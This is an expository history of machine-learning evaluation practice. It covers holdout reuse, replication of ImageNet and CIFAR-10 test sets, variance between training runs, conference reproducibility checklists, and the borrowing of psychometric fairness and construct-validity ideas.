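*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a reusable holdout, in which an algorithm called Thresholdout sits between the analyst and the test data. When the analyst asks for a model's accuracy, the algorithm computes it on both the training data and the holdout. If the two figures are close, the analyst gets the training figure and learns only that the holdout agrees. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets the holdout figure plus a little random noise, and the algorithm deducts one from a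 fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. Adding noise is a technique from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group while revealing very little about any one member.

The group tested this on data in which the correct labels were coin flips, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 variables unrelated to the labels. She picked the variables most correlated with the label in the training data and kept only those with a similar correlation in the holdout. A classifier using 500 selected variables was over 63% accurate on the ordinary holdout. Thresholdout prevented this, but its answers could be off by up to four points.

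The Ladder does a similar job for competitions. A team gets a new score only if its model beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. If the margin is one percentage point, a team can improve at most about a hundred times, however many models it submits, which limits what it can learn about the hidden answers. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, which is enough for a leaderboard.

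Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, the largest host of machine learning contests, through their algorithm, the Ladder. The rankings hardly changed. That shows the Ladder does little harm, but the replay was a weak test of its benefits because the teams had barely overfitted. Blum and Hardt also found that, among the top ten on the public leaderboard, only the eighth and ninth submissions differed significantly from the leader after a Bonferroni correction.

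In 2015 Blum and Hardt hoped to see the Ladder used in a live competition. Researchers at Sage Bionetworks then reported in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) that the Ladder itself overfits severely when the test set is small. Kaggle kept its existing defence of splitting each test set into a public part, which supplies the scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes the same arrangement.

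The two algorithms were therefore only discussed in papers. Kaggle, however, enforced the old textbook rule in one important respect, since it based the final ranking on data on which no team had received feedback. The Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest to predict film ratings, had worked the same way from 2006. Researchers who published results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 had no such second test.

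### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets to find out whether reuse had spoiled the two benchmarks. After a first trial on CIFAR-10, they repeated the original procedures for both as exactly as they could in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection that its makers had used, and two graduate students took the role of the original labellers. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to the website Flickr at about the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, checked the labels under nearly the same instructions as before. The team then tested a decade's worth of published models on the new images.

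| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 → 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 → 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 → 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
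| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |

All the models did worse on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The drop on ImageNet equaled about five years of progress. But their ranking barely changed, and most of the changes were between models with nearly equal scores.

Three things could have caused the drop, and Recht and colleagues separated them in a formula. Let S be the old test set and D the population it came from, S′ and D′ the new ones, and L a model's error rate:

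$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The drop in accuracy on the new test images could come from adaptive reuse of the old test set, a difference between the two populations, or chance. Chance was too small to explain it, because with 10,000 images the 95% interval is at most about one point either side. Comparing older models with newer ones helps tell reuse from a change of population. Newer models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old test set, so they should have lost the most accuracy if reuse were to blame, but they lost less than older models. On CIFAR-10 the new accuracy was close to 1.69 times the original minus 72.7 points, so models with original scores of 90% and 95% would score about 79% and 88% on the new images, and the five-point lead would grow to more than eight. On ImageNet the slope was 1.11, so leads grew less.

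The remaining possible explanation was the images, and accuracy turned out to depend heavily on how the team chose them. Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidate images and picked those that showed, say, a particular breed of dog. The team used how often workers had picked each image to build three ImageNet test sets. On the set that matched the original selection frequencies as closely as possible, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. It was 3.2 points lower on images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher on the most frequently picked images. All three sets had correct labels. The range of about 14 points was as wide as the gap between the worst and best neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet, the 2012 winner, and a few models tuned to match it.

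An accuracy of 83% on ImageNet therefore partly reflects how its makers cleaned their data. Claims that a program had passed human accuracy also depend partly on data cleaning, especially since a small experiment on CIFAR-10 suggested that people found the new images that were hardest for the models no more difficult than the old ones.

Recht and colleagues could not rule out, as they admitted, that reuse had inflated all the scores by about the same amount, which would have left the models' ranking unchanged. A clean check would need new items from exactly the same population, and for the MNIST digits some existed. The dataset's makers had originally prepared 60,000 test digits, but only 10,000 were widely used. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the other 50,000 in 2019 and observed no overfitting on them.

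### 120 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle splits each test set into public and private parts, which allowed a similar check on a much larger scale. The parts are normally random portions of the same data, so differences in data collection can't explain a gap between a model's two scores. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

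Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at 34 competitions scored by accuracy. Across all submissions, a better public score went with an equally better private score in every competition except one, whose organisers had not split the data at random. Among the top 10% of submissions, which teams had presumably adapted most, they found a little inflation, about one percentage point in a contest for the insurer Allstate with 24,532 submissions. They found more significant gaps between public and private scores than chance would produce, although with nearly 200,000 test items even a trivial gap is significant. The five competitions with large average gaps all had either a very small test set or a flawed split, and in one of them all the test data came from the brain recordings of seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum for protection against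 adaptive overfitting, and questioned whether limits on reuse make results more reliable.

*Kaggle Chronicles* is more pessimistic and calls the public leaderboard easy to overfit. However, it plots competitions picked for their large gaps, so the plots show that the problem occurs but not how often. A 2021 check on *MS MARCO*, a benchmark for ranking documents in a search, gave a result in between. The leader on the public leaderboard could expect to come third or fourth on 45 private queries, depending on the measure. With so few queries, the drop may be noise.

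Kaggle teams knew that hidden data would decide the prize, so they had a strong reason not to optimize for the public score. Their restraint is poor evidence that reusing a test set would be harmless without a hidden one. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 replications are better evidence on that, because the researchers who built the tested models had no such incentive.

### Rankings replicate, scores do not

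Hardt concludes from these studies that the main scientific product of a benchmark is its ranking of models, and that the scores themselves don't carry over even to very similar data. The ranking on ImageNet largely agrees with the rankings on CIFAR-10 and many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Label errors seem to have little effect on rankings either. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* reports mistakes in about 6% of the labels on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and correcting them left the ranking unchanged.

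In *Datasets*, Hardt and two co-authors use the same results to defend shared test sets. If every researcher collected a fresh one, as the strict rule suggests, the differences between test sets would obscure the differences between models. Reusing one public set keeps the comparison fair, even if nobody should take the score literally.

It is less certain why the order held. One explanation is that the models are very similar. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. A new model that errs on the same images as the old ones has little chance of outscoring them by luck. Even without this effect, a test set of 50,000 images could be used to evaluate about 257,000 models fixed in advance,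 with every score within one percentage point of the truth at 95% confidence. Similarity raises that number about fourfold. The calculation does not cover models chosen after seeing earlier scores, for which Mania and colleagues could prove a better bound only under stronger assumptions.

Another explanation is competition. Researchers mostly publish a model only if it clearly beats the record, and others then build on the record-holder and forget the failures. The field would in effect be using the Ladder without adopting it. The match is loose, though, because researchers also tune settings directly on test images and see every exact score. Recht and colleagues found little in their data to favour either explanation, and Mania and colleagues expect that several are true at once.

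The case for reusing test sets is therefore good, within limits. The evidence covers classification, mostly of images, with large test sets and models whose scores are well apart. A one-point lead may still not be real. PNASNet and NASNet swapped ranks on the new ImageNet test, and the top Kaggle entries are often statistically tied. The evidence also doesn't help a hospital that needs to know how often a classifier will be wrong, because that requires an accurate score as well as a correct ranking of models.

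### Why language models have less protection

Hardt does not expect the earlier stability to carry over to language models. ImageNet models mostly learned from the same known training images, so none had an advantage in preparation. Language models can differ in how much they have already trained on material for the task, so Hardt proposes giving every model the same additional training on such material before testing it.

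Language models also do many tasks, and benchmarks for them merge the results into a single ranking. Hardt compares this to an election, where every method of combining votes has defects. Adding a few weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the top models, and the more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking is to such irrelevant changes. As models overtake the people who grade them, researchers increasingly use other models as judges, which tend to favour their own output. Statisticians have methods to correct this bias with a small number of human grades. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best such method helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would.

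Some newer tests are also much smaller than the ones that held up under reuse. The ARC Prize, a contest built on visual reasoning puzzles, keeps its evaluation tasks private, but each reported score still leaks a little information about them. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the contest's organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting because they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 tasks by 2024. A set of 100 tasks is one hundredth of the minimum size that Roelofs and colleagues had suggested.

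## 2017 to 2022: Variance between training runs and the conference checklist

The researchers who built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 kept the trained models fixed and changed the images. Most papers, however, make a claim about a method, such as a new network design, and the model that earned the score is only one of many the method could have produced. A neural network starts with random weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and usually sees its training examples in random order. Two models trained with the same design on the same data therefore make somewhat different mistakes and get different scores. Fixing the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices, makes a run repeatable, but a different seed would still give a different score.

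The standard error over test items does not include variance between training runs, because it describes only one trained model, and a reader who wants to use the method will have to train a new one.

### One method, many scores

Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, evaluated 50,000 networks on five tasks that involve labelling words in text. One task was to find names, such as those of people and places, and was scored by F1, which combines the share of the names a system finds with the share of its finds that are correct. For two then-recent systems, changing only the random seed could change the score by one percentage point, enough to make the same system look like the best in the field or mediocre.

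Some differences between seeds were statistically significant, with p-values below 0.0001. One trained network can therefore outperform another by a statistically significant margin even when its design is no better.

In *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) compared the spread between runs with the gaps between published results. They trained an image classifier 74 times and a reading-comprehension model 370 times without changing any settings. The middle half of the classifier's scores spanned 0.98 percentage points, while the typical gap between successive published results on that benchmark was 0.86. For the reading model, the figures were 1.20 and 1.15. If the scores follow a bell curve, a second run of either model has roughly a one-in-five chance of beating the first by at least the typical published gap.

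Authors often made this worse by training several models and reporting only the best. Suppose that a method's test score averages μ over many runs, with a standard deviation of σ. A researcher trains five models, picks the one with the best score on a validation set (data set aside for such choices), and reports its test score. On average that score will be

$$\mu + 1.16\,\rho\,\sigma,$$

where ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores. For the best of ten runs, the factor is 1.54 instead of 1.16. The inflation therefore depends on ρ. If the researcher picks the model by its test score, ρ is 1, and the best of five image classifiers gains about 0.85 points, as much as the typical published gap. With an honest validation set, ρ for that classifier was only 0.10, so nearly all the gain disappears.

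The gain from extra runs returned when the settings varied too. For the reading model with randomly chosen settings, ρ was 0.83, and the expected accuracy of the best model rose from 61.3% with one run to 63.3% with five. A laboratory with more computers could therefore publish a better score for the same design.

Bajgar and colleagues proposed reporting the expected best score for a stated number of runs, estimated from a larger set of runs and given with a confidence interval. They kept the focus on best scores because a company that trains five models and deploys the best one cares about the best of five.

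### Reinforcement learning and the handful of runs

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Its early choices affect the experience it collects later, so a lucky start can have lasting effects. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Peter Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as though they came from different algorithms. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper on deep reinforcement learning that Henderson's group reviewed, including their own, had used five seeds or fewer.

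Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the demonstration shows that this can happen but not how often. If one algorithm's true mean score is higher than another's by one standard deviation of the scores between runs, a t-test with five runs of each will detect the difference less than a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 17 runs of each.

Few researchers could do that many runs, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for better ways to evaluate algorithms with only a few in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). Reinforcement learning researchers usually test an algorithm on many tasks, such as a set of video games, and combine the scores. Agarwal's group recommended combining them with the interquartile mean, which is the average of the scores after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. It needs fewer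 runs than the median to reach the same precision.

They computed the uncertainty of the interquartile mean with a stratified bootstrap. Suppose an algorithm has played 20 games, five times each. For each game, the computer draws five scores at random from the five available, allowing repeats, and then calculates the interquartile mean of all 100. It does this thousands of times, and the range of the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. The bootstrap can only reuse scores from the existing runs, and with only three runs per task the intervals came out too narrow.

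*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) adapts the method to AI agents that operate ordinary software. Because some scenarios are harder than others, resampling only an agent's repeated attempts greatly understates the uncertainty. The adapted procedure therefore resamples the scenarios as well.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, modelled the whole process that leads to a benchmark score. They found that data sampling, starting weights and the choice of hyperparameters (the settings a researcher fixes before training) all markedly affected results. An error bar that reflects only variation between seeds is therefore likely to be too short.

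### What papers reported

Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, reviewed papers from the 2017 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, then called NIPS), one of the field's leading conferences. From 679 abstracts they selected 121 papers that proposed a method for predicting labels or values from tables of data. They deliberately set a low bar, checking only whether each step of the argument was present, not whether the statistics were correct. Of these papers, 32% gave confidence intervals, none with an explanation of how they were calculated. Only 3% made a formal comparison between methods, such as a significance test.

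Bajgar and colleagues searched the text of all 194 papers from the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), 174 of which had a section on experiments. They also looked at two reading-comprehension benchmarks. None of the more than ten papers on the Children's Book Test used a significance test or a confidence interval, and neither did any of the four ICLR papers with results on SQuAD, a popular set of questions about short passages.

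In a smaller survey, *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, Trosten read ten highly cited papers from CVPR, the leading computer vision conference.

| Survey | Papers | Confidence intervals or other uncertainty | Formal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajgar and colleagues | 194 at ICLR 2017 | 11 mention "confidence interval" | 11 mention a testing term |
| Király and colleagues | 121 at NeurIPS 2017 | 32% | 3% |
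| Trosten | 10 at CVPR, 2016 to 2020 | None | None |

These figures are not directly comparable. A word search misses papers that print a margin beside each score without calling it a confidence interval, and counts papers that only mention the term. Trosten judged the ten papers alone, and picked five of them because they were the most cited. Still, all three surveys found that formal tests were rare. Even the highest share of papers with confidence intervals, 32%, was not clearly better than Demšar's counts for ICML between 1999 and 2003.

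### The 2019 reproducibility programme

Joelle Pineau, a co-author of Henderson's paper, was also the first author of *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020), which describes a three-part NeurIPS programme that turned some of these concerns into conference policy. The conference expected, but did not require, authors to release the code for accepted papers on new algorithms. It invited volunteers, many of them students on university courses, to try to reproduce accepted papers, and they took on 173. It also required all authors to fill in a checklist about what their paper contained, which borrowed heavily from one that *Nature* used for the life sciences.

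Pineau and colleagues used "reproducibility" to mean getting the same result from the same data with the same tools. This is a different goal from measuring variance. If researchers release their code and fix the seed, anyone may be able to reproduce a lead exactly, even if it came from a lucky seed.

The share of accepted papers released with code rose from less than half in 2018 to about 74% in 2019. Reporting of error bars was weaker. In the 2019 checklist, 87% of submissions claimed to define clearly the measures or statistics they reported, but 36% marked error bars as not applicable. Theory papers can explain only part of this, because 89% of submissions said they described how their experiments were run. At least a quarter of all submissions must therefore have had experiments and still considered error bars inapplicable.

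### The question on error bars

NeurIPS (2021) then announced a broader paper checklist, which also covers ethics and social impact and takes some of its wording from the earlier one. The 2021 version asked "Did you report error bars", with variation between random seeds as its example. A paper could answer yes without reporting error bars for every result. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), a report on an experiment with NeurIPS's own reviewing, answers "Yes" but notes that one figure has no error bars because there was no straightforward way to derive them.

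By 2024 the checklist question had become whether a paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined", or other appropriate information about statistical significance. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) reprints the checklist with the paper's answers, including nine guidelines under this question. Under these guidelines, authors should state which source of variation the bars cover, how the bars were calculated, and whether they show the standard deviation or the standard error. With five runs, the standard error of the average is less than half the standard deviation, so readers need to know which one a bar shows.

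The growth of these demands annoyed Benjamin Recht, who had led the ImageNet replication. His *standard error of what now* (2025) called the single line of 2021 "not the worst question" but the later emphasis a "weird obsession with statistics". Recht joked that one of "the two cultures" was trying to strangle the more successful one. The phrase comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who contrasted people who assume a model of how data arise with people who judge algorithms by how well they predict. Recht's own work gives the complaint some support, since the ranking of image classifiers held up on new data even though few of their builders had followed statistical advice.

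On the scale of uptake, the checklist is binding, but error bars are only requested. NeurIPS rejects submissions that lack a checklist without reviewing them. The instructions, which the unrelated paper *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) reprints, allow "Yes", "No" or "NA" with a justification of one or two sentences. NeurIPS calls "No" perfectly acceptable with a proper justification, and gives the example that error bars would have taken too much computation. A copy of the guidelines in *paper information checklist* adds that answering "no" or "n/a" is generally not grounds for rejection.

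### How truthful are the answers, and do they matter?

Pineau and colleagues listed the accuracy of the checklist answers as an unresolved question. The best evidence is about code. In 2019, authors said they had included code with about 40% of submissions, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those. Some reviewers may have overlooked a link, so the remaining claims were not necessarily all false. Checking an error bar is harder than checking for code, because a reviewer has to work out what the bar represents.

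Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of programs that handle human language, introduced their own checklist in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 sets of answers from four conferences. Papers with more "yes" answers were generally accepted more often. But the submissions with "yes" to every question, about 6% of the total, had acceptance rates 3 to 10 percentage points below average, depending on the conference. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors clicked through the form without answering carefully, and that reviewers judged the paper rather than the answers.

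The NeurIPS 2019 checklist's questions about empirical results included one on error bars. For all but one of these questions, papers with a "yes" answer had lower than average acceptance rates, and papers with a "not applicable" answer had higher ones. Pineau and colleagues could not explain this pattern, which may reflect the papers' topics. It gives no evidence that reviewers rewarded error bars. Only 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers were useful for evaluating a submission.

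In 2024, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues offered some authors a language model that compared their checklist answers with their paper before submission (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, 2024). Authors used it for 234 submissions, and a notable number of them had answered "No" on error bars. Authors sent a paper back to the assistant 40 times after reading the feedback, and in three of those cases they changed "No" on error bars to "Yes". Every participant received suggestions to improve at least 8 of the 15 answers, which makes the assistant's warnings hard to take seriously. Authors could also get better marks from it by making up justifications, so a conference could not safely use it to enforce the checklist.

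### Before and after the checklists

Magnusson and colleagues compared the checklist answers for accepted papers with a manual check of 50 papers from 2018, before the language-processing checklist existed. Reporting was more common after the checklist was introduced for eight of the ten items they could compare, including summary statistics such as means, variances and error bars. The comparison probably overstates the checklist's effect, because it compares authors' accounts of their own papers with an outsider's findings. Even so, fewer than half of submissions claimed to give summary statistics. The wording of the questions also had a large effect. One conference asked for a specific measure of how performance varied with the number of settings tried, while the next year's meeting accepted any summary statistic, and the share of "yes" answers differed by 27 percentage points.

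In a much larger study, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues used a language model to check 56,800 papers for seven kinds of documentation. The papers came from five leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS, from 2014 to 2024. The share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%, but the increase began before the checklists. Reporting grew faster after a checklist arrived in only 15 of 35 combinations of conference and kind of documentation, which is what chance would produce.

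The one consistent exception was the description of hardware. At NeurIPS, the share of papers that included one had been growing by less than one percentage point a year, and after 2019 it grew by nearly twelve. Authors can describe their computers in a sentence, which may be why a checklist was enough to get them to do it. Error bars were not among the seven items, so the study does not show whether the NeurIPS question about them changed how often authors report them. Error bars take much more work than a sentence, so the hardware result is a poor guide to how authors responded to that question.

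### The cost of training again

The main objection to reporting variance between runs is that repeated training costs too much. NeurIPS accepts this as a justification for not reporting it, and Trosten calls it legitimate. The language-processing checklists also show signs of the problem. Magnusson and colleagues found a pattern of authors reporting running times and hardware but not summary statistics, and suggested that these experiments might be too expensive to repeat.

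Bajgar and colleagues answered that no general method can deal with random results without repeated evaluation, so researchers should choose designs they have the compute to evaluate properly. They mainly criticized teams that already trained many models and used the extra runs to find a better score. Such a team could report the spread without training any more models.

For teams with less computing power, the choice of runs matters as much as their number. Suppose that each run's score has a variance of σ² and that any two runs have a correlation of r because they share something, such as the same split of the data. The average of k runs then has a variance of

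$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right).$$

With σ at one percentage point and r at 0.25, the average of 100 runs still has a standard deviation of 0.51 points. Four independent runs do slightly better, at 0.50. The extra runs mostly don't help because all 100 share the same random error. Bouthillier and colleagues found something similar in practice. The ideal procedure, which repeats the tuning for every trial, took too much computing to be practical. An approximate procedure took about one fifty-first of the computing, and it came closer to the ideal when it varied more sources of randomness.

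None of this helps if a single run uses up the whole budget, as it does for the largest language models. How serious that is depends on the claim. If the claim is that a new training technique is better, one large run of each version is weak evidence. Several smaller runs would show how much results vary by chance, although the variation may differ at full size. But if a company is making a claim about one finished model that it sells access to, the variance between training runs hardly matters to its customers, because they will never use the models that other seeds would have produced. The choice of test items still adds uncertainty, which can be estimated without training the model again.

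## 2018 to 2021: Research on bias brings in test fairness and construct validity

Error bars and repeated training runs help a reader judge whether a score would come out the same again, but they can't show whether the score measures the ability in its name. Researchers who studied bias in automated decisions brought that question into machine learning because the models they studied were used to test people, rather than being tested on benchmarks. A court might use a model to score defendants, for example, or a hospital might use one to rank patients. Psychologists had argued for decades about how to test people fairly, so much of their work applied directly.

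### Fairness definitions from the 1970s

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination by most employers and by universities that received federal money. Critics soon asked whether hiring and admission tests broke the law, and between 1966 and 1976 testing researchers published a series of mathematical definitions of a fair test. Machine learning researchers began a similar effort in 2011. Hutchinson and Mitchell, both at Google, compared the two efforts in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2019), which they presented at a new conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

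Several definitions turned out to be the same:

| Testing researcher | Definition of fair selection | Later counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Guion (1966) | People equally likely to succeed in a job are equally likely to get it | A special case of individual fairness (2012) |
| Cole (1973) | Of those who would succeed, the test selects the same share in every group | Equality of opportunity (2016) |
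| Linn (1973) | Of those selected, the same share succeeds in every group | Predictive parity (2017) |
| Petersen and Novick (1976) | Cole's condition, plus the same share of correct rejections in every group | Equalized odds (2016) |

The older researchers had also noticed that such definitions conflict. Suppose a share p of a group would succeed, and the test selects a share T of those people and a share F of the rest. The share of selected people who succeed is then

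$$\frac{pT}{pT+(1-p)F}.$$

Suppose a test selects 80% of the applicants who would succeed (T) and 20% of those who would not (F) in each of two groups of 100. This satisfies Petersen and Novick's definition. If 50 people in the first group would succeed, the test selects 40 of them and 10 others, so 80% of those selected succeed. If only 20 people in the second group would succeed, it selects 16 of them and 16 others, so only half of those selected succeed. The test therefore doesn't meet Linn's definition. No test with the same T and F in both groups can meet it when p, the share who would succeed, differs between the groups, unless F is zero.

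This conflict reappeared in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. Journalists showed that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, which could be true even though the error rates differed.

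Hutchinson and Mitchell thought the more useful lesson was how the earlier effort had ended. Research on definitions of fairness nearly stopped after a special issue of a measurement journal in 1976. Nancy Cole, who had proposed one of the definitions, concluded in 2001 that three decades of work had produced no agreed way to decide whether a test was fair. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this partly to the lack of any rule for choosing between definitions, and partly to researchers drifting away from the needs of law and politics. In 1976 the testing researcher Robert Linn had urged colleagues to state openly the values behind each definition, but machine learning researchers seldom did so. They also rarely asked whether fairness belonged to a model or to a particular use of it, although moving a model's cut-off score can change whether it is fair. They had no equivalent of DIF, the item-by-item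 check that testing companies still use.

All the definitions in the table share the weakness of assuming that someone knows who "succeeds". Robert Thorndike, another testing researcher, objected in 1971 that participants in the debate had assumed the outcome to be "a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure". An outcome such as an arrest or a supervisor's rating needs checking as much as the test does, and psychometricians already had a theory for checking measures, called construct validity.

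### How psychologists came to define validity

For much of the early twentieth century, testers checked a test by correlating its scores with an outcome, such as later performance at work. That fails for constructs such as anxiety or intelligence, because no single outcome is an adequate standard. Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to observable behaviour and to other constructs. Each connection yields a prediction, and testers gain or lose confidence in a test as those predictions succeed or fail.

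Psychologists can eventually come to trust such a network over the evidence it started from. They first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. Cronbach and Meehl noted in 1955 that if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained of stupidity, psychologists would by then look for an explanation in the child's study habits or the teachers' judgment before they blamed the test.

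Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, offered a more practical check. They argued that every score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it. Two questionnaires on different traits may correlate only because some people tick "yes" to everything. To separate the two influences, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulates all the correlations. Convergent and discriminant validity require measures of the same trait by different methods to correlate more strongly than measures of different traits, even when those share a method.

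Their classic failure was a test of social intelligence that Thorndike had studied in 1936 alongside a test of mental alertness. Both contained parts on memory, comprehension and vocabulary, which can stand for three methods:

| Parts compared | Correlations |
|---|---|
| Social intelligence, by different methods | 0.23, 0.30, 0.31 |
| Mental alertness, by different methods | 0.38, 0.48, 0.58 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.31, 0.47, 0.48 |
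| Different traits, different methods | 0.29 to 0.40 |

The parts of the social intelligence test correlated with each other no more strongly than with unrelated parts of the other test, so there was no evidence that it measured a separate trait. A researcher who had looked only at the first row would have seen three positive correlations and might have accepted the test as valid. Researchers could make the same mistake with a "reasoning" benchmark whose scores correlate with those of other benchmarks because all of them use multiple-choice questions.

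Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organization, then extended the idea beyond the meaning of scores. His *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979) treats the quality of a test as a scientific question and its use as an ethical question that depends on social consequences. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* includes both questions in a single concept of construct validity. In 2004, the Dutch psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues narrowed the concept again. In their realist view, a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores.

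The disagreement matters when an accurate measurement leads to a bad decision. Suppose a kitchen designer correctly measures the standing height of a client who uses a wheelchair, and sets the worktop to match. On Borsboom's view, the tape measure is valid and the designer made a mistake. On Messick's view, validity concerns how the measurement is used, and this use was invalid. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the two positions are compatible, because an account like Borsboom's defines validity, while one like Messick's describes how to argue for a particular interpretation of a score.

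In adopting construct validity, machine learning researchers borrowed a standard that psychologists themselves often failed to meet. Campbell and Fiske found few published multitrait-multimethod matrices, and most of those showed poor validity. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

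### Care costs in place of care needs

Abigail Jacobs of the University of Michigan and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research brought the theory to people who build automated systems. They circulated *Measurement and Fairness* in December 2019 and published it in 2021 at the conference where Hutchinson and Mitchell had spoken. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argued that a defendant's risk, a teacher's effectiveness and a patient's need for care are constructs. Nobody can observe them directly, so a system infers them from something observable, using a measurement model that rests on many assumptions.

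Even measuring height takes such a model. If h is a person's true height, each reading is

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n,$$

where $\epsilon_n$ is the error. With an accurate ruler the errors average out over many readings. On dating websites they don't, because both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Collecting more profiles would only make the wrong average more precise.

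Their most instructive case concerns American programmes that give extra help to patients with complex health problems. To find the patients who would benefit most, many providers used models that predicted future costs from past ones. This approach used costs as a proxy for need, and need as a proxy for benefit. But costs depend on access to care as well as on health.

Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care a year. The first gets all of it, but the second lives far from a clinic and gets only $6,000 worth. A model that predicts costs perfectly will predict $10,000 and $6,000, so a programme that admits patients with predicted costs above $8,000 will admit only the first. The usual test on held-out data will show no error, because the held-out labels are also costs.

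Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model, in which only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black. Jacobs and Wallach would have expected the opposite, because Black Americans are in poorer health on average. They count this as a failure of discriminant validity, since the scores reflected something other than need. Obermeyer's group also found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health, which is a failure of predictive validity.

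Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of validity. Researchers have since applied the list to language models that grade other models' answers, as in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025). Jacobs and Wallach warn that convergent validity, or agreement with other measures of the same thing, can be misleading. COMPAS counted a new arrest as a new crime, so its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that did the same. The agreement would seem to confirm the scores, although police make false arrests and miss many crimes.

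Other investigators had already found the harm in all the main cases Jacobs and Wallach discuss. Their paper is therefore better evidence that validity theory explains such failures than that a validity check would have caught them in time. Jacobs and Wallach also concede that the checks take time and insist that validity is always a matter of degree. That is sound psychometrics, but it gives conference reviewers no fixed threshold to enforce.

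### Faults in tests for stereotypes

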